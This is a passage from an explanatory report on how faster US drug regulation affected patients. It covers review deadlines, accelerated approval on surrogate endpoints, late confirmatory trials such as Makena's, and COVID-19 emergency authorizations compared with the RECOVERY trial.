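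The remedies they suggest include a second look in January at drugs approved just before the year ends and a cap on any month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. They do not claim that laxer review is harmful on balance, since regulators who are usually too cautious might do more good by relaxing, though it would still make little sense to relax only in December.

### What patients gained from faster review

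A count of later warnings and withdrawals leaves out patients who recovered because a drug reached them sooner. The best-known estimate of that benefit comes from the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated the economic value of the earlier access that the user-fee law had made possible and converted it into a gain of roughly 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that the FDA reviewed under the law and that later left the market for safety reasons.

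Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is more than twice that upper limit. But the benefit is an economic estimate, not a measurement of how long patients survived. The estimate of harm also omits drugs that stayed on sale with inadequate labels, which Carpenter and colleagues suspect cause much of the damage. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that strict review also leaves patients with fewer new drugs in the long term, because the expense discourages companies from developing them.

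A deadline can save lives overall even if some reviews would be better finished late. Suppose a time limit brings 100 drugs to patients six months earlier, and each drug prevents 200 deaths a year. The limit saves 10,000 lives. Now suppose 25 of the reviews end in a rush, which leaves serious dangers off three labels and causes 1,000 deaths per mislabelled drug. The limit still saves 7,000 lives. But giving those 25 reviews one more month would lead to about 400 deaths through delay, and could prevent up to 3,000. In 2008, the FDA authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary, Fierce Pharma reported.

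Some members of the patient groups that had campaigned for faster approval came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who said "We have arrived in hell", because campaigners and regulators had together released toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that the drugs worked. The activist was describing the whole drive for speed and did not mention deadlines.

### Reviews in one or two months

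The FDA's recent national priority voucher pilot set a review target of one to two months, much shorter than the target in the user-fee law. The agency awarded vouchers to drugs that matched one of five national priorities, and companies could not transfer their vouchers. According to McGovern, a council of officials from several disciplines took part in the review.

At a public hearing in June 2026, companies suggested improvements to the pilot, while several observers criticised the whole idea (RAPS, *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program*). By July, companies wanted to know how the FDA planned to make the pilot permanent (RAPS, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*). In November, Liu reported that the FDA appeared to have paused it (2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).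 Barrie noted that experts had consistently questioned how the agency chose the winners (2026, *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*). Kuntz reported that new awards stopped amid the leadership instability that followed Makary's departure (2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*).

It is too early to judge the safety of the voucher drugs. Among drugs that had a safety event in the study by Downing and colleagues, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. There are also only 22 voucher drugs. If a third of drugs eventually have a safety event, about seven of the 22 would have one after an ordinary review, and an increase from seven to ten could easily be due to chance.

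The good record of drugs reviewed in under 200 days is not much reassurance about voucher drugs either. Many of those reviews may have been short because the evidence was easy to assess, whereas the FDA selected voucher drugs for their national importance. If reviewers find a difficult question in the sixth week, a one- to two-month target leaves them at most a few weeks to answer it.

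## Stand-in measures and postponed confirmation: accelerated approval

A review deadline can save only months, because the trials before review take most of the time a drug needs to reach patients. In 1992, the year Congress set the review deadlines, the FDA began granting accelerated approval, which shortens the trials. The agency created it for serious or life-threatening diseases after pressure from people with AIDS, many of whom were dying before long trials could finish.

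Accelerated approval saves time in two ways. The company measures a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement such as tumour shrinkage, in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. It also runs the decisive trial, called the confirmatory trial, after the drug is on sale. If tumours shrink within six months but a survival trial takes four years, patients can get the drug three and a half years earlier. The FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one if the confirmatory trial goes well, and can withdraw the approval if it goes badly.

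A company can sometimes use a surrogate without having to run a confirmatory trial. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of LDL cholesterol, which the FDA accepts for regular approval because extensive evidence links lowering it to fewer heart attacks and strokes. Accelerated approval is for surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, infectious diseases accounted for 65% of accelerated approvals in the first ten years of that period, and cancer for 83% in the last ten.

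### When a surrogate is valid

Patients whose tumours shrink usually live longer than patients whose tumours do not, but this does not make shrinkage a valid surrogate. Suppose 100 people with cancer take a drug that has no effect on how long they live. Forty are fit and will live 24 months, and 60 are frail and will live 9 months. The drug shrinks tumours in 30 of the fit patients and 10 of the frail ones. The 40 patients whose tumours shrank live about 20 months on average, and the other 60 live less than 12. Shrinkage predicts survival here because the drug shrinks tumours more often in the fit patients, who would have lived just as long without it.

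A surrogate is valid if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome. To check this, researchers collect many randomised trials and plot how much each drug changed the surrogate against how much it changed the outcome. If the points lie close to a line, the line gives a reasonable forecast for the next drug of the same kind. In cancer, the points often do not lie close to a line. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes only a weak to moderate association between the usual surrogates, such as tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival (the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies), and survival or quality of life.

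The amount of HIV in a patient's blood, the viral load, proved a good surrogate. In 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to indinavir, an early protease inhibitor, based on laboratory measurements. Within a year, a randomised trial of 1,156 patients showed that adding indinavir to two older drugs reduced the rate of AIDS or death from 11% to 6%. Drugs that lowered the viral load in other trials also tended to prevent illness, and the FDA came to accept lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for regular approval. One reason the surrogate works is that the virus causes the disease, so a drug that lowers the viral load acts on the cause.

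Extra heartbeats were a dangerously misleading surrogate for the risk of death. People who have many of them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to continue treatment or take a placebo. Patients who stayed on a drug died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

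Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that a surrogate for benefit generally contains no information about harm. If a cancer drug prevents five deaths per 100 patients by slowing tumours and causes six by damaging the heart, progression-free survival may look excellent even though the drug increases deaths overall. Something similar happened with Avastin, which received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008. It slowed the disease at first, but deaths from the treatment offset some of the gain, and four later trials showed no improvement in survival.

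The early trials are also poor at detecting harm directly. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The median early trial had 143 patients. By the rule of three, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect one patient in 48, although the company will usually have given the drug to other people too. In 70 of the 102 cases, the trial had no control group, so researchers could not easily tell whether the drug or the disease had caused a death or a blood clot.

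Andexxa, which reverses the effect of blood thinners in patients with dangerous bleeding, shows how long a drug's harm can stay uncertain after accelerated approval. The FDA approved it in May 2018. Clots are common in these patients anyway, and the main study in bleeding patients had no control group, so it could not show whether the drug caused more of them. In a later randomised trial, clots formed in 14.6% of patients who received Andexxa and 6.9% of those who received usual care, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026). The FDA concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits, and the approval ended in December 2025.

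Even when a surrogate is plausible, regulators have to decide how large a change in it is enough. People with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack a muscle protein, and those with a milder form of the disease typically have 10 to 50% of the normal amount. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to restore at least 10%. Eteplirsen restored less than 1%, but the FDA approved it in 2016 despite sharp internal disagreement.

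### How the approvals turned out

The best-known count of how these approvals turned out is *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), which identified 129 cancer indications, or approved uses of a drug, that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. The 46 approved from 2013 to 2017 had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown better survival or quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43%), according to the American Association for Cancer Research, yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Another 10 (22%) had left the market, and seven (15%) were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years.

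At least nine of the 29 conversions were therefore granted without proof that patients lived longer or felt better. This is possible because the FDA may accept another surrogate as confirmation. Of the 48 conversions among all 129 indications, 19 relied on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival. Seven relied on tumour shrinkage, which is often the measurement that supported the accelerated approval.

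Conversion also makes it harder to get the missing evidence later. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* quotes Cliff as saying that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it then has more trouble getting further trials finished or a drug withdrawn. The company has little reason to start a survival trial voluntarily, since a bad result could hurt sales. The problem extends well beyond accelerated approval. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates.

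Newer studies found broadly similar results. Tibau and colleagues covered every cancer indication from 1992 to 2022, and Naci and colleagues covered 90 from 2012 to 2020. Friends of Cancer Research, which supports the pathway, counted approvals for all diseases in *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*.

| Study | Approvals covered | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided | Benefit shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
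| Liu and colleagues | 46 for cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% | Survival or quality of life in 43% of all 46 |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 for cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% | Survival in 33% of conversions |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 for cancer, 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% | Survival in 49% of conversions |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 for all diseases, 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% | Not studied |

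The FDA had granted more than half of the 110 undecided approvals in the last row within the previous four years, so the undecided share is less alarming than it looks. The survival figures are low partly because some trials had no usable survival data, while others measured survival and saw no improvement. Tibau and colleagues also scored 98 of the confirmatory trials on a European scale that counts quality of life and side effects as well as survival. Of these, 47% showed a high benefit and 23% a low one.

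Researchers agree that failed drugs now leave the market sooner. Liu and colleagues found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, found a fall from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Kaltenboeck and colleagues counted six cancer indications withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since.

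Liu and colleagues found that the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while Jenei and colleagues found that it fell from 4.3 to 2.3. Liu's comparison covers only 29 conversions of drugs approved over five years, so a few unusual drugs could produce the trend. Jenei's may be biased towards showing a fall, because a drug that received accelerated approval in 2021 could count as converted by 2024 only if the decision took three years or less, so slow conversions are missing from the recent figures. The same bias could exaggerate the fall in withdrawal times, though hardly enough to explain all of it.

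### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. Of those who received the hormone, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. Birth before 37 weeks was a surrogate for the outcome that mattered, the baby's health. The placebo group's rate was much higher than the researchers had expected, so those women may have been at unusually high risk to begin with.

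The confirmatory trial had been under way since late 2009. But American obstetricians were recommending the hormone, and once Makena was on sale, few of their patients had much reason to join a trial with a one-in-three chance of receiving a placebo. The researchers therefore recruited in other countries, and about three-quarters of the 1,708 women in the trial lived outside the United States, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. The trial finished in 2018, and the company announced the result in March 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost equally common with the hormone (11.0%) and the placebo (11.5%). Serious complications or death affected 5.6% of the babies in the hormone group and 5.0% in the placebo group.

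The company argued that the foreign women in the trial were at much lower risk than the Americans for whom doctors prescribed Makena, so the trial could not show that the drug failed in the United States. The difficulty of recruiting Americans had slowed the trial and made its result easier to dispute. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency proposed withdrawal a year later, the company contested it, and a second panel voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal in October 2022. The FDA took Makena off the market in April 2023.

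Makena therefore kept its approval for 146 months. About 97 of those passed before the trial result was known, 19 more before the FDA proposed withdrawal, and another 30 before the decision was final. A faster trial would have shortened only the first period, because the other two, a third of the total, came after the company and the FDA knew the result.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, clears a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed. Further analysis suggested that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's advisers voted against regular approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval instead, using amyloid removal as the surrogate, and three of the advisers resigned.

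A surrogate normally stands in for an outcome that nobody has had time to measure, but Biogen had already measured the outcome for aducanumab, and the evidence was too weak for regular approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues list the use of accelerated approval as a "salvage option" among the signs that a drug will do badly. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted its coverage of drugs that target amyloid because it doubted the link between amyloid and patients' condition. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result.

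A related drug, lecanemab, received accelerated approval in January 2023, when its confirmatory trial was essentially complete. The FDA converted the approval to a traditional one six months later, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Why confirmatory trials run late

HCPLive describes a study of 177 confirmatory trials that the FDA required between 2012 and 2021. Of the 100 that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Lateness was much more common outside cancer, at 93%, according to RAPS. Some trials are slow for good reasons, since a disease that progresses over ten years takes a long time to study, but late trials missed deadlines that the FDA had set with such difficulties in mind. For cancer drugs that it approved on trials without a control group, for example, the FDA allowed more than five years for 34% of confirmatory trials, according to *Comparison of the conditional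 approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*.

Companies have much less reason to hurry a confirmatory trial once the drug is on sale. Suppose a drug earns $400 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing the trial. If it succeeds, sales continue much as before. If it fails, the company may lose the whole $400 million a year. Finishing the trial a year later is therefore worth about $160 million to the company on average, so the incentive to delay exists even if no one acts in bad faith. In 2022, the health department's inspector general wrote that companies "may have little incentive to complete trials promptly", according to RAPS.

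The inspector general made the same point about patients, who may see no reason to join a trial when a doctor can prescribe the treatment. In the trial, they might receive a placebo or an older drug instead. Friends of Cancer Research considers the problem especially serious for rare diseases outside cancer, where there are few patients to recruit.

Regulators can be slow to act on negative trial results. The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, describes a study in which withdrawal came between one and 47 months after the negative trial was published. Doctors responded sooner. Use of atezolizumab for breast cancer had been growing but fell after the negative findings appeared, while the drug was still on sale for that use. Publication can therefore protect many patients before the regulator acts, provided the company finishes the trial.

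Companies have formally contested only three withdrawals, those of Avastin, Makena and the cancer drug Pepaxto, but patients often oppose withdrawals as well. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the FDA still granted it regular approval for children who could walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency abruptly demanded that shipments stop. Parents campaigned for the treatment's return, and the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could walk. For a family with no other treatment, even weak evidence of benefit may be a reason to keep a drug available.

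A long wait for regular approval is a warning that a drug may not improve survival. Among the conversions from accelerated to regular approval that Tibau and colleagues studied, drugs that improved survival converted after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. This is partly because researchers need fewer patients and less follow-up to detect a large benefit. Doctors and patients can still take a delay into account, whatever its cause.

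### What early access is worth

The strongest evidence for accelerated approval is that some drugs saved many people who would otherwise have died waiting. Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients received cancer drugs early under approvals granted from 2012 to 2020, and together gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022. The average gain was roughly five months per patient, but very few patients gained close to that amount. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the total gain. Of the 90 approved uses, 41 produced no gain and four appeared to shorten lives. About 30,000 patients took drugs for uses that later lost their approval.

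These figures are based on the assumption that, without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the date of the actual conversion or withdrawal. A company that could sell nothing before finishing its trial would probably have finished it sooner. When Naci and colleagues assumed that early access lasted at most 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the estimated extra cost to Medicare fell from about $263,000 to $179,000 per year of life gained. The longest periods of early access may therefore have provided the least benefit for the money. In breast cancer, the final decision took an average of 36 months for drugs without a survival benefit and 16 months for drugs with one.

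The estimate may also be too low, since it usually counts no gain for drugs without survival data. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a larger estimate of 263,000 life-years gained among 911,000 cancer patients. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients in ordinary care and found better results with most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than with existing treatments. Most of these researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and their comparison was not randomised, so the patients who received the new drugs may already have been fitter.

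Defenders also object to treating survival as the only acceptable proof of benefit. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* attacks the paper by Liu and colleagues and gives the example of Gleevec, which turned a deadly form of leukaemia into a manageable disease. The FDA approved Gleevec in 2001 on surrogate endpoints and converted this to regular approval two years later, based on progression-free survival. No randomised trial has tested whether the drug extends life, and none will, because doctors could not ethically withhold it. Two of the conversions that Liu and colleagues highlighted were for drugs that treat the same leukaemia.

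Even when a survival trial is feasible, it can understate a drug's benefit. Suppose patients on the old treatment live 20 months, and a new drug adds six months if they take it from the start but five if they take it only after their cancer grows. If every patient in the control group switches to the new drug when their cancer grows, the trial compares 26 months with 25 and finds a difference of only one month. If nobody switches, it compares 26 with 20, but patients in the control group die five months sooner than they would have if they had switched. BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025) reports that Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, urged companies to avoid such switching in confirmatory trials. He also announced that the agency would compare the surrogates used in past approvals with patients' later outcomes.

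The Gleevec argument is convincing when the effect on a surrogate is enormous and the disease's usual course is well known. It is much weaker for a drug that delays tumour growth by a few weeks, where side effects could easily cancel the benefit. Outside cancer, the record seems somewhat better. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 approvals from 1992 to 2018, three-quarters of which the FDA converted to full approval. Patients got these drugs about four and a half years sooner. One confirmatory trial in five failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and the agency often added black-box warnings after approval, though it withdrew none of the drugs for safety reasons.

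### Starting the trial before approval

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawal and made companies report on their trials every six months instead of every year. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre, went further than the law required. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that he would refuse accelerated approval without a confirmatory trial under way, even for a drug that had shown safety and efficacy.

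The law did not define "under way". In March 2024 the FDA rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of the state of enrolment in its confirmatory trials, and a company executive complained that nobody had explained the standard (BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?*). The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 generally requires that enrolment has begun but sets no minimum number of patients (the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*).

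Confirmatory trials that start early produce decisions sooner after accelerated approval. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years when it was not. FDA figures in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* show a smaller gap, 3 years against 4.9. Part of the difference arises because a trial that starts a year earlier will finish a year earlier than another of the same length. Companies may also start early when they expect good results, so forcing a reluctant company to start early could save less time than these comparisons suggest.

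Some evidence suggests that companies changed their behaviour after the law. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that of the 11 new drugs and biologics granted accelerated approval in 2023, only one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had no confirmatory study under way or complete. But the change began earlier. For cancer drugs, the share with a trial already running rose from 63% in 1992–2013 to 85% in 2014–2024, according to IntuitionLabs, and the law was in force for only the last two years of the second period.

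Contested withdrawals may also have become faster. The FDA took seven months to remove Pepaxto under the new procedure, compared with 30 months for Makena and 11 for Avastin under the old one. But Pepaxto was an easier case than Makena because its confirmatory trial had shown more deaths among patients who took the drug.

The requirement can be hard on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The company had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only on approval. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025, with enrolment in the trial to begin in early 2026. If the agency had insisted that the trial be running first, the company might never have been able to afford it.

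Makena's confirmatory trial would have satisfied the draft guidance, since it had been enrolling women for more than a year before approval. It was delayed by the recruitment that remained. Requiring full enrolment before approval would solve that problem but could postpone approval. If a trial takes two years to enrol its patients and three more to follow them, waiting for full enrolment could take away two of the five years that accelerated approval would otherwise save. However, the sale of the drug could no longer draw away patients the trial needs, and the trial should produce its results about three years after approval.

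## Lowering the standard of proof: COVID-19 tests and treatments

A company seeking accelerated approval must still show convincingly that its drug affects the surrogate endpoint. In a public health emergency, the FDA can accept weaker evidence. Congress created this power after the attacks of September 2001, and the agency used it heavily against COVID-19 in 2020.

### The emergency standard

The FDA can grant a temporary emergency use authorization only after the US health secretary declares that an emergency justifies the use of unapproved products. For COVID-19, the secretary did this for diagnostic tests on 4 February 2020 and for drugs on 27 March. The table compares the legal standards for emergency use authorization and full approval.

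| | Emergency use authorization | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" | Substantial evidence for a drug, reasonable assurance for a device or test |
| Controlled trials | The FDA considers them if they exist | Normally required for a drug |
| Is it safe enough? | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | Benefits outweigh risks when patients use it as the label directs |
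| Alternatives | No adequate, approved and available product | Not part of the test |
| How it ends | The FDA revokes it or the emergency declaration ends | The product leaves the market |

The word "potential" lets the FDA count a benefit that nobody has demonstrated. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) conclude in *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* that the lower standard gives the agency flexibility but allows it to authorize products with less robust data on safety and effectiveness.

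### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020, a federal agency that develops and buys emergency medicines asked the FDA to authorize hydroxychloroquine and the closely related drug chloroquine for COVID-19, and the FDA agreed the same day. Both are old malaria drugs, and doctors also prescribe hydroxychloroquine for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, so their side effects were well known.

The evidence of benefit was weak. The drugs stopped the virus from multiplying in laboratory experiments. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. In France, 20 treated patients had less virus after six days than a comparison group, but the researchers had not assigned patients at random, and the amount of virus was only an indirect measure of recovery. The FDA limited the authorization to hospital patients who could not join a trial.

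The most obvious omission was a randomised comparison, but the FDA had also hurried its interpretation of the laboratory work. In a review submitted on 15 May, 48 days after the authorization, FDA pharmacologists re-examined the publications used to support it and found that those publications had compared the wrong drug concentrations. With the right comparison, the recommended doses were too low to stop the virus, and much higher doses would have been too toxic. The review alone did not prove the drug useless, because it could still have helped by calming the immune system.

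Randomised trials supplied the missing evidence. In a trial of 150 hospital patients, hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any faster. Results announced on 5 June from the British RECOVERY trial showed no reduction in deaths. Within 28 days, 27.0% of 1,561 patients given hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 given only usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out a large benefit. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June.

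It is hard to say how much harm the authorization did. The FDA cited reports of serious heart problems and several cases of a blood disorder. *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2020) found a small excess of cardiac deaths (0.4 percentage points) but no increase in new major heart rhythm problems. Doctors were also prescribing the drug so widely before the authorization that it was already harder to supply patients with other diseases. Officials also skipped factory inspection. Rick Bright, a senior official at the agency that had requested the authorization, objected that some imported doses came from plants in India and Pakistan that the FDA had never inspected. The FDA replied that it had tested samples of the drugs (Associated Press, *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus*, 2020).

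Regulators could also be too quick to stop research. On 22 May, *The Lancet* published a study, based on data from a small company called Surgisphere, that linked hydroxychloroquine to dangerous heart rhythms and death. That day, Britain's drug regulator let the RECOVERY trial continue but withdrew its approval for other hydroxychloroquine trials. *The Lancet* retracted the study two weeks later because its authors could not verify the data, and the journal's editor called it a fraud. The regulator did not let the other trials resume until 26 June, when the first wave of infections had receded and few people wanted to join.

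One of those trials, COPCOV, tested whether the drug could prevent COVID-19 in people who did not yet have it. Its co-leader describes the episode in *Expert report on the development and trials of new and repurposed therapeutics* (White, 2025), written for the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. In 2024, COPCOV and 11 similar trials together suggested that hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine reduce the risk of illness by about 20%. White argues that this might have justified wide use before vaccines arrived. The Surgisphere study was one of several reasons for the delay, but the rush to act on it meant that researchers lost weeks when infections were common.

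### Antibody tests

An antibody test checks blood for signs of past infection. On 16 March 2020, the FDA allowed companies to sell these tests without submitting their accuracy data for review, so the tests did not have to meet even the emergency standard. Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the agency they planned to sell one, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech.

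The FDA had dropped the independent check of accuracy from its evaluation. Even a small error rate can make many positive results wrong when few people have had the disease. Suppose 5% of a city's residents have been infected, and a test detects 90% of them but also gives a positive result for 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 residents, 45 would correctly test positive and about 48 would wrongly test positive. More than half of those who believed they had antibodies would have none, and some might take risks at work or at home as a result.

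A laboratory can do this check without the months of follow-up that a drug trial requires, by running the test on blood stored before the pandemic, which cannot contain antibodies to the new virus. If 300 such samples all test negative, the false-positive rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Checking 164 products would still have required staff, equipment and suitable samples, but more staff, equipment and samples could have shortened the work.

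In April the FDA warned doctors about the tests' limitations, and in May it tightened the policy. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, Shah and Shuren presented the change as part of carefully balancing risks and benefits. By February 2021, Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, was more critical. He and a colleague, Timothy Stenzel, called the original policy "flawed" and wrote that they would not have let companies sell the tests without review if they had known what would happen. MedTech Dive reports that the two also blamed government officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

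Closer screening revealed that many products fell short. By then the FDA had dropped 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign companies on an import inspection list, according to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*. The agency dropped some tests for failing to meet other standards, so not all 225 were necessarily inaccurate. Shuren and Stenzel proposed evaluating tests faster in future emergencies, but requiring authorization before sale.

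### Convalescent plasma

People who recover from an infection have antibodies in their plasma, the liquid part of their blood. Doctors hoped that transfusing this "convalescent plasma" would help patients who were still ill. On 23 August 2020, the FDA authorized it for hospital patients with COVID-19. More than 70,000 Americans had already received it, according to Healio's *FDA OKs convalescent plasma for COVID-19 amid questions about its usefulness* (2020).

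Most of these patients had taken part in a national programme led by the Mayo Clinic, but the programme had no untreated group. Live Science's *FDA allows wide use of plasma for COVID-19 with little data* explains that researchers could only compare some plasma recipients with others. If patients who received antibody-rich plasma did better than those who received weaker plasma, the antibodies might have helped them, but without random assignment, they might also have been healthier to begin with. Even a fair comparison between these groups could not show whether patients would have done just as well without plasma.

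The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, then misinterpreted the result at a White House briefing, suggesting that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 severely ill patients. The 35% was a relative reduction in deaths. If 12 patients in 100 would otherwise die, a 35% reduction saves about four of them. POZ reports that Hahn apologised two days later.

The agency's own staff were more careful. In the decision memorandum, they acknowledged that the evidence did not come from well-controlled randomised trials, called for more such trials and warned doctors not to treat plasma as standard care. A week later, the panel that writes national treatment guidelines found no adequate randomised evidence that plasma was safe and effective (NIH's *The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel’s Statement on the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020)). The Infectious Diseases Society of America had wanted such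 evidence before any authorization.

The main loss was what researchers could have learned from 70,000 treatments. If 10,000 of those patients had joined a randomised trial with two equal groups, and about 12% of them had died, researchers could have measured plasma's effect on the death rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. Such trials were difficult to organise because they needed recovered donors and sick patients in the same area. Authorization could also draw patients away from the trials, as approval had done with Makena. The Hospitalist's *Convalescent plasma actions spark trial recruitment* describes this concern about plasma.

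RECOVERY eventually compared plasma with usual care in more than 11,000 patients and found no difference in deaths. White notes that plasma did not clear the virus faster either. The FDA revised its authorization three times, and since December 2021 it has limited plasma to patients with weakened immune systems, who may not make enough antibodies of their own.

### How RECOVERY worked

The RECOVERY trial, led by researchers at the University of Oxford, kept random assignment and simplified almost everything else. The trial team says it set up the trial in nine days. Enrolment began on 19 March 2020, nine days before the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 11,303 patients in 176 hospital organisations had joined by 8 June.

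The hydroxychloroquine result came after 78 days and the dexamethasone result after 89. Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation, and some experts had expected it to make COVID-19 worse by helping the virus multiply. RECOVERY compared 2,104 patients given the drug with 4,321 who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those receiving usual care, which amounts to about one life saved for every eight ventilated patients treated. Among patients receiving only oxygen, the death rate was about 18% lower with the drug.

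Dexamethasone did not help patients who needed no oxygen. Of those who took it, 17.8% died, compared with 14.0% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors could hardly have worked out from their own experience which patients to treat. Hospitals began using the drug within hours of the announcement. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, which introduced the UK inquiry's report of April 2026, cites an estimate that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021.

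Several simplifications made this speed possible:

- The first drugs were already in use for other diseases, so researchers did not have to establish their basic safety.
- Enrolment took little effort. White writes that an admitting doctor found it easier to include a patient than to leave the patient out.
- The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which hospitals could record without extra scans or blood tests.
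- Patients and doctors knew who was receiving which drug, so nobody had to make or distribute placebos.
- Several drugs shared one comparison group. Four separate trials with 2,000 patients in each group would need 16,000 patients, while four drugs and one shared group need only 10,000.
- An independent committee examined interim results, so the trial could drop a drug or announce a benefit without waiting for a fixed end date.

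The organisers also had unusual help from regulators and ethics reviewers, who hurried their approvals, and from the country's chief medical officers, who endorsed the trial. The trial drew on one of eight studies that the UK had prepared after the 2009 flu pandemic and kept ready for the next outbreak. Even at the peak of the first wave, some hospitals enrolled 60% of eligible patients, according to the UK government.

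These choices had drawbacks. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* criticises the trial for lacking a placebo and a defined standard of care, and for grouping together patients on very different amounts of oxygen. Knowing who took the drug matters less when the outcome is death than when doctors must judge whether a patient feels better, though it could still influence the rest of a patient's care. White adds that nobody established the best dose in detail. A simple trial with 28 days of follow-up would also be a poor way to detect late harms from a new drug.

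### Is there time for a control group?

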